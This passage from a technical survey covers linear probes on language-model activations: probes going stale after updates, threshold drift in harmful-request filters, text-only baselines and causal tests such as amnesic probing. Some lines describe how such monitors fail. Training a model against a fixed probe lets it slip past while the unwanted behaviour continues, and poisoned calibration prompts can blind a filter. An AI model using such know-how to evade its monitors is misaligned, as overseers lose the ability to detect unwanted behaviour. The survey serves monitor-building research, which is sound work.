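The updated models had usually kept the information. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining the probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models and finds a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then works on the converted activations. Duan tried this on 216 cases, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. Success required recovering only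 half of the lost AUROC, a lenient standard, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. The repair failed when Duan paired the activations of different texts or used a random matrix.

Training a model against a fixed probe can also make that probe unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the model's activations cross the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour continues.

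### Large changes that a probe barely notices

Other updates leave probes almost unaffected. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

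The training set was XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on types of prompt left out of training, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

This happened even though the models had changed considerably. Tsatsos calculated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model, and found that it had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two groups of activations were round clouds of equal size, a probe pointing θ degrees away from the best direction would keep cos θ of the separation between them, which is 82% at 35 degrees.

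A loss of this size has a limited effect on AUROC. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model scored 0.930, which corresponds to clouds whose centres are 2.09 standard deviations apart. 82% of that distance is 1.71 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of 0.89. The old probe scored 0.90 on the distilled model, compared with 0.91 on the original. In all four distilled models, the old probes kept more of the separation than predicted from the angle.

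This is partly because the probe's score is w·h + b, so an update affects it only by changing w·h. An activation can move a long way at right angles to w without changing the score. If an update changes w·h by the same amount for every text, the ranking of the scores stays the same. The AUROC falls only if the update reorders the scores in a way that mixes the two categories.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

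A uniform shift in the scores doesn't change the AUROC, but it can make a filter with a fixed threshold much less accurate. In the earlier example with seven requests, a threshold of 0.65 flagged none of the four harmless ones. If an update raised every score by 0.1, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but the harmless request that had scored 0.6 would score 0.7 and be flagged, raising the false positive rate from zero to 25%.

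Shire and Kim looked for this effect in 16 updates between publicly available models. They trained probes for harmful requests on the older model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and threshold to the newer model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, which gave 18 results. The table shows six of these results.

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
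|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

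In the first row, the share of harmless prompts that the filter flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives 17.4 rather than 15.12 ÷ 1.01 because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this change. In the last row, the scores fell, and the filter caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. The AUROC barely changed in either case, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

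The false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 results in the study's first set, which were mostly updates from a base model to a chat model. In the second set, mostly updates to chat models, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the type of update may not explain the difference. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper that found the same pattern in two other model families, with a 5% target. There is also a sign of it in Tsatsos's results, where probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

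A developer can detect the problem without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and comparing the average and spread of their scores with the old values. In the first set of updates, Shire and Kim applied this check at every layer they tested. It caught 92% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. The check also correctly cleared 90% of the remaining cases.

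Choosing a new threshold from the same stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target on average. This fix depends on the stored prompts being harmless. If an attacker slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, those ten account for all of the 1% false positives allowed, and the new threshold is above every harmless prompt's score. With such a set, the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

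Duan's method of converting the new activations preserved the AUROC but did not reliably correct the false positive rate. Shire and Kim found that this rate was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests with one way of fitting the conversion matrix, and in 13 of 27 with another. A developer who uses the method should therefore also reset the threshold.

### Why the studies disagree about AUROC

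Most of these results are consistent with each other. An update can leave the information in the activations, change the direction that best separates the categories, and shift all the scores, and the balance of these effects varies between updates. But Duan found large drops in AUROC after more than 40% of LoRA updates, while Shire and Kim found no such drop across nine LoRA fine-tunes at their chosen layer when they averaged over probe seeds.

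The studies' results differ partly because they tested different tasks. Probes for personal information accounted for almost half of Duan's large drops, and the other two studies tested only probes for harmful requests. However, Duan's probes for harmful requests also had large drops in 36% of cases.

Probe design probably also matters. Duan used the activation of a single token, six fixed layers and at most about 600 training examples. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, trained on 3,200 prompts, and chose the layer and the penalty on held-out data. At other layers, the AUROC of their probes fell by up to 0.11, or up to 0.16 with a weaker penalty. A weak penalty lets a probe rely on small differences between activations, which an update can easily disturb. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tsatsos used the same weaker penalty and only 450 prompts without a large loss. The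 three studies also used mostly different models and updates, so comparing them cannot show how much each design choice matters.

A different kind of feature may survive updates better. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of a few hundred reference texts, called anchors. For each anchor, they join the activations from all layers and calculate the angle between the two lists:

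feature = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

Here u comes from the text, v comes from the anchor, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. With 300 anchors, every text has 300 features, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model can therefore work on a different one, after the new model has processed the anchors once.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model would score at least 0.84 on another. These probes also lost less accuracy than ordinary ones after model updates. Some probes transferred poorly, though. The AUROC for predicting the correct answers to exam questions from MMLU stayed at 0.96, whereas for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

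### Classifiers that use only text

A fine-tuned classifier that runs as a separate model takes only text as input, so updating the chatbot does not change the features the classifier uses. If the classifier checks users' requests, the developer can replace the chatbot without testing the classifier again. A classifier that checks the chatbot's answers should still be tested on the new chatbot's answers, which may differ in style.

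A fine-tuned classifier is independent of updates to the chatbot only if it is a separate model. The LoRA adapters that Obeso and colleagues trained to detect hallucinations depend on the chatbot's own weights, so an update can affect them as it can a probe.

A model update can make a probe out of date, but retraining the probe often takes little enough compute that this is manageable. When the labels describe the texts themselves, such as whether a request is harmful, they stay valid after an update. The developer can run the texts through the new model once, train a new probe and set a new threshold, provided they kept the texts and not only the old activations. When the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as which of its answers contain invented facts, an update can also make the labels out of date, and the developer then has to collect new ones.

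## Whether the probe reads the model or only the text

A probe can be accurate, repeatable and up to date while relying only on a text's wording. Activations carry information about the text's words, length and format, and a probe can use any of these that happens to predict the label. A program that counts words would find many of the same cues without running a language model, so researchers compare probes with classifiers that have less access to the model, or none.

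### How to make a bread

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests from the last-layer activations of several chat models. They took the harmful requests from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. On new requests from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100%, usually above 95%.

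Naive Bayes compares how often each word occurs in the two categories. When the categories are equally common, its score is

score = Σ count(word) × log(frequency in harmful texts / frequency in harmless texts)

If "bomb" is 20 times as frequent in harmful texts as in harmless ones, each occurrence adds 3.0 to the score. Each occurrence of a word that is half as frequent in harmful texts subtracts 0.7. The score is a weighted sum of word counts, where a linear probe would use activations.

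The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also detected at most 43% of the harmful requests in two other datasets. They had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful dataset. Probes are prone to this when each category comes from a different dataset, because any difference in style between the datasets then predicts the label.

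### Four baselines

The table lists four comparisons in rough order of strength.

| Baseline | What it means if the probe does better | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The probe uses more than which words occur | Word order or meaning that any good text classifier could use |
| A separate text encoder | The activations make the label easier to find than the encoder does | The encoder may be too small or unsuited to the task |
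| Another model's activations | The activations contain something specific to this model | The model's answers may already express it |
| The model's own answer probabilities | The activations contain something the answer doesn't express | The probe may have found it in the wording |

The last row shows why a strong baseline doesn't replace the weaker ones. If a model answers a question badly, the probe and a word count might both beat its answers.

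*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) compares probes with two text baselines on 1,128 questions, each assigned to one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. A baseline using only word counts reached 73%, because verbs such as "define" and "design" are strong clues to a question's level. A sentence encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, reached only 62%, even though it can represent meaning. Testing only the encoder would have overstated the probes' lead by 11 points, so it is safer to try several text baselines and report the best.

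### What only this model could reveal

Any capable model can detect whether a request is harmful, so other models' activations should contain that information too. Comparing a probe on the monitored model with a probe on another model is more informative when the label describes the monitored model itself, such as whether it will answer a question correctly.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before it answered. Some probes used the model's own activations for the question, and others used a different model's. On the full test sets, the two kinds did about equally well, except that one model's own activations gave a small advantage on factual questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions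 and 75% of mathematical ones.

The researchers therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on the other model's, by up to 0.08 in AUROC at the best layer. On mathematics, they had no consistent advantage. The published differences imply that even the better probes had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on the disputed factual questions, so the private signal is weak. This selection also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because whenever that model is right the first model is wrong, so any sign of its own success in its activations predicts the wrong result.

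Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, report a much stronger signal. Their probes separated facts a model knew from facts it never got right with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, while question length gave at most 0.58 and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. They also tested a probe on the activations before the first layer, which scored about 0.5. That control can't detect word cues, because the probe used the last token of the prompt, which is the same formatting token for every question. They didn't test word counts or another model's activations as controls. Another model's activations might work well, since 76% to 99% of the facts on one model's list of unknown facts were also unknown to another.

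Activations may add more when the label is a decision the model makes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features, and predictions of whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up by 7.4 points.

### The claim that models know more than they say

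Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, applied a linear classifier to the activations at the tokens that state an answer. It detected errors better than existing methods, and they concluded that models encode information about whether their answers are true. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, even though a linear probe can recover the size of such numbers to within about 2.3%. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model on the activations, using only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answer.

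A written answer is a weak baseline, because a model writes the same "YES" whether it gives that word a probability of 51% or 99%. The underlying scores contain more. Before writing a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. For a yes-no question, the useful quantity is

YES-minus-NO score = (w_YES − w_NO)·h

where h is the final activation and w_YES and w_NO are the output weights for the two words. This is a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own training instead of the researcher's labels.

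The output score also has to suit the task. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) answered multiple-choice science questions with a direction computed from 50 examples. With Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 48% for choosing the answer whose words had the highest probability under the model. But scoring answers by the probability of their words never shows the model the four options together. In a later version, titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, the direction did worse than the model's best scores for lettered options.

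Adding activations can still improve a good baseline built on the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds them to such a baseline for detecting wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. On a task where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, it rose by less than 0.005, because the identifier alone was almost enough to predict the label.

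### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the cause of one such gap. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, which usually reversed its meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

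The arguments had 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 and classified 90% of the conclusions correctly.

Classifiers that used only the text did much worse than the probe. The overlap between the words of the conclusion and the premises gave an AUROC of 0.76, and a text encoder gave 0.64. The researchers do not report results for a classifier based on ordinary word counts, which could have exploited words such as "not". But they tested the probe on 73 invalid conclusions with almost the same words as the valid ones, rearranged to change the meaning, and its AUROC was still 0.90.

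Even so, much of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone. When the researchers removed the premises from the model's input, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82, even though no one can judge whether a conclusion follows without seeing the premises. Many of the altered conclusions were probably just less plausible. The exception was conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, where removing the premises cut the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.59. For these, the probe must have used the model's comparison of the conclusion with the premises.

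A probe on the larger Phi-3.5-mini reached 0.99, so the verdict was not specific to this model. It was also mostly present in the small model's own output, where the YES-minus-NO score had an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. This score was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for all 1,200, which means the model answers YES to every one.

Suppose the score is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. Counting only the two words, the sigmoid gives YES a probability of 98% for the valid conclusion and 88% for the invalid one, so the model writes YES both times. Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to 2.93, so an answer counts as YES only if the probability of YES is above about 95%. Both examples are then classified correctly. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81% on structures they had not used to choose the threshold.

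No other threshold could have done much better. The average scores for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages, 0.86 standard deviations from each, puts 80.5% of each group on the correct side.

Setting the threshold at the median score required no labels and also gave 81%, but the researchers could do this only because they knew half of the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81% as well, mainly by shifting the scores until about half were below zero. Letting the model reason before it answered raised accuracy to 90%, the same as the probe.

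The probe's lead over the YES-minus-NO score almost disappeared in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the YES-minus-NO score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the middle one's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

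The right threshold also depends on the prompt. The researchers tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, and accuracy fell as the average score moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave only 63% to 83% accuracy on another. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, one model's AUROC fell to 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Reversing the score would correct that, but moving the threshold can't.

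### Threshold, missed verdict or no verdict

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than guessing:

- The threshold is in the wrong place. The answer score ranks the texts well, and a new threshold repairs the answers.
- The output misses the verdict. A probe does well but the answer score is near chance, so a developer needs the activations.
- There is no verdict to find. The probe and the answer score are both near chance. (A more flexible probe might still find something.)

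The small model's logic results were mostly a threshold problem, with a small part of the verdict missing from the output. To test whether the same measurements could give a negative result, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct one for some other path, so the position alone gave no clue. The model again output YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the answer score reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover. For two or three moves, they reached 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests a weak verdict that was partly missing from the output.

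These tasks are artificial, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The result may not extend to remembered facts. Villuri and colleagues cite earlier work that scored candidate answers to factual questions with both activations and token probabilities and still found a relative gap of 40% in favour of the activations.

### Mistakes that show in the answer

Most claims about hidden knowledge come from a different setting, in which the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues recreated this setting with the logic problems by asking models to write the conclusions. As a baseline, they used ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete.

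When they labelled answers by matching keywords, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.87 on new structures and the probe had 0.86. They then labelled the answers using two language models, whose judgments agreed almost perfectly. For the model with 4 billion parameters, under a strict standard, the features had an AUROC of 0.95 and the probe had 0.82. Adding the activations to the features did not help. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text without a probe.

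Keyword labels make this problem worse. Answers with more of the expected words are more likely to be labelled correct, so any classifier that picks up the answer's wording will seem to detect correctness. Keyword matching accepted 15.7% of the answers, while the strict judges accepted 5.5%. Probes on the activations just before the answer had a similar weakness. On new structures, four measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than every probe.

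### Security flaws in code

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, August 2026) compares probes with models' written answers on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. On new functions whose types of flaw appeared in the training data, probes on five models were 72% to 77% accurate. The same models were right 49% to 52% of the time when asked whether each function was vulnerable.

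For this test, Wiryadi reports only the accuracy of the YES/NO answers, not the probabilities behind them. A model that called every function vulnerable would also score about 50%, so the gap could be a threshold problem like the one in Qwen3-0.6B, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. If it is, choosing a threshold on the probabilities would recover much of the difference without a probe.

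Wiryadi does report answer probabilities for another test, on 147 real vulnerabilities of types not in the training data. The table shows how often each method scored the flawed function higher than its fixed version.

| Model | Probe | Answer probabilities | Answer probabilities after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
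| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |

A misplaced threshold can't explain these differences, because ranking two functions needs no threshold. The probes may therefore have found a weak signal that the models' output didn't reflect. But the probes' lead over answer probabilities after reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Without reasoning, that model ranked about two-thirds of the pairs backwards, so reversing its scores would have beaten the probe.

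The study also has no text-only baseline. A security fix often adds a check or a call to a safer function, so the length of the code or a few function names might identify the fixed version. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), which used other collections of vulnerable code, a classifier given only word counts reached an F1 of 0.86 on one dataset, where the best published system had 0.96, and 0.62 on another, where the best had 0.68. Until someone runs a similar classifier on Wiryadi's pairs, the probes' results are weak evidence that the models recognise security flaws.

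### Queries written to mislead

The best evidence that a probe uses more than surface cues comes from tests in which those cues point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues built such a test in *Structured but Silent* (October 2026). They trained probes to predict three things about a user's request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it involves calculation or other processing, and whether it requires changing something, such as making a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right, so guessing would score 12.5%.

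On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models scored 92% to 95%, while the text baselines (two kinds of word-count classifier and a text encoder) scored 83% to 86%. A second test used 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests looking up live data, but already contained the requested number. On these requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text baselines 36% to 39%, so the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24.

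The activations therefore provided information that word counts and the encoder did not. The probes' accuracy still fell by 30 to 34 points, so they may have relied partly on the same cues, although the misleading requests may also have been harder. Language models wrote and checked these requests, so the text may contain other patterns that a probe could use.

Choo and colleagues also claim that the models' internal representations contain information that their written answers don't show, because the written classifications of the ordinary requests were only 54% to 69% accurate. The prompt included four labelled examples, while the probes were trained on 1,600. The researchers do not report answer probabilities, so the objection to the code-security study also applies to this gap between the probes and the written answers. It does not apply to the probes' lead over the text baselines, because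 every classifier in that comparison had the same training examples.

### When a surface cue is good enough

An engineer may not mind if a filter relies on surface cues. Suppose certain phrases occur in 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. A filter that detects only those phrases will catch 95% of harmful requests with a 1% false positive rate for as long as the traffic stays the same. Such a filter is safe to use for sorting a fixed archive of documents, since its contents don't change.

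The engineer should still run a word count. If it does as well as the probe, it is the better choice, because it needs no access to a language model and won't become outdated when a developer updates one. A match also suggests that the filter may be fragile. If attackers learn to avoid the phrases in half of their requests, the filter in the example will catch only 47.5% of all their requests, and test data from before the change won't reveal the problem.

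A claim that the model represents a property has to hold even when the cue in the text doesn't match that property, however rarely that happens. If a probe gives "How to make a bread" the same score as "How to make a bomb", its accuracy on ordinary requests is no evidence that the model represents harm. The same problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, where obvious differences between the groups of prompts inflated some published scores. To support a claim about the model, researchers need test pairs in which only the wording or only the property changes.

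## Whether the model uses or understands what a probe decodes

A probe that predicts a property far better than any text-only classifier shows that the property is decodable. It does not show that the model relies on the property when it writes an answer, or that the model understands the property. Those are separate claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the property | Very little, because activations preserve most of the text |
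| A simple probe can decode it | High accuracy on new texts, compared with text baselines and control tasks |
| The model's behaviour depends on it | Changing the property in the activations changes the output in the expected way |
| The model understands it | The same dependence across wordings, subjects and tasks, and a definition of understanding |

### Information that is present but useless

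If the activations still identify every word of a text, they contain whatever anyone could work out from those words. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics as an example. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines its answer. In Shannon's information theory, the effort of calculating doesn't matter, so the question already contains all the information in the answer. In this sense, even the tokens that enter the first layer contain the answer, 408.

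Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the effort into account. They give the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their measure depends on a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

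Here Y is the label and X is the activation. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(correct label) that any predictor in V can achieve when given the activation. H_V(Y) is the lowest average achievable without the activation. If half of the texts are harmful, the best predictor without activations gives each label a probability of 0.5, for an average of 1 bit per label. If the best linear probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the average falls to 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

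The earlier example of sarcastic reviews shows how a model can create usable information. A review was favourable when two numbers had the same sign. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, the best linear probe gives every review a probability of 0.5, so linear probes have no usable information. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product, a linear probe on that layer can classify every review correctly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The layer received no new information about the review, but it computed the product, which a linear probe cannot do.

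This is why it is worth claiming that a property is decodable, but not merely that information about it is present. If a linear probe can decode the property from a middle layer but not from the first, the layers in between have computed something that makes it linearly decodable. The claim only makes sense for a stated kind of probe. If V, the set of functions the probe can use, includes every possible function, V-information is the same as Shannon's mutual information.

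### The argument from probing to understanding

The argument that a successful probe shows understanding has four premises:

1. The probe predicts the property accurately on new texts.
2. It does so by reading the property itself, not something that usually accompanies it.
3. A model's activations carry a property only if the model uses it.
4. A model that uses a property understands it.

It is much harder to show that a probe detects the property itself than to check its accuracy on new texts, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. In their earlier test of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes, accuracy on common facts fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added statements containing "not". Training the probes on other negated statements did not fix this.

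A researcher can add negations to the data, but other confusions are harder to remove. Testing a truth probe requires statements whose truth is settled. Nearly all such statements are also easy to verify online and widely accepted by scientists, so a probe that had learned either of those properties would score just as well, even on a larger test set of the same kind.

### Properties that a model carries but does not need

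Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the assumption that a model encodes only the information it uses. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network tell the three categories apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample of the original pairs.

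They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table shows the probes' accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its activations over each sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property held constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property held constant |
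|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject's number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object's number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy by less than a point, but starting the networks with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered accuracy on tense by about 19 points. Most of the information about tense therefore came from earlier training on general text, and the probe's success is weak evidence of what the network learned from the task.

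The filtering was imperfect because the automatic tense labels agreed with the probing dataset's labels for 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units carried less of this irrelevant information and did the task equally well. Large language models have far more capacity, so they probably carry a lot of information that they never use.

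### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test is to remove the property and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, edited the activations to delete the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on the result. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

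Deleting directions does some damage whatever they represent, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random ones. The last two columns of the table show word-prediction accuracy, which was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
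| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with accuracy 26 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. For types of name, the probe's lead was only 7 points, but removing the information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word-prediction accuracy (0.09), though six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

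The evidence for grammatical relations, in the first row, is much weaker than the evidence for parts of speech. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage, so only about 5 points of the 87-point loss can be due to grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for predicting words.

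The kinds of errors also suggest that BERT uses part-of-speech information. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about broad parts of speech cut its accuracy on words like "the" and "a" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the examples the researchers inspected, its guesses changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". A model that had lost part-of-speech information should make mistakes like these, but general damage would not make them especially likely.

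If removing information from a layer doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, this shows only that later layers don't need it. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer didn't affect its accuracy in predicting hidden words, but removing them from some middle layers reduced it. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find. After the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so BERT had largely reconstructed the information from what remained.

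Newer studies also find that probes can decode information the model makes little use of. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode how deep the nesting was, how far apart brackets were in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the first two had almost no effect on the task. Blocking the attention link that carried the third made performance collapse, but the comparison is not exact because this is a different kind of intervention. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often recover a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

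### How to test a single direction

Studies of current chat models usually change one direction instead of hundreds:

1. Average the activations of texts with the behaviour and of texts without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction v.
2. To add the direction, replace each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove it, replace h with h − (h·v)v.
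3. Let the model write its answers, and count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Repeat the test with a random direction of the same length.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and v = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction. Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4), whose product with v is 5. Subtracting h's component along v, which is 2v, gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose product with v is 0. Later layers then get no information along v, while the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

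Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, for example when the model can also produce the behaviour in another way.

### From a probe to an intervention in Llama

Jalal-Kamali (2026) carried out all of these steps in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. He gave six language models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with their trained values, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification on 42 of the 100. Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would ask, using its activation at the last token of the prompt.

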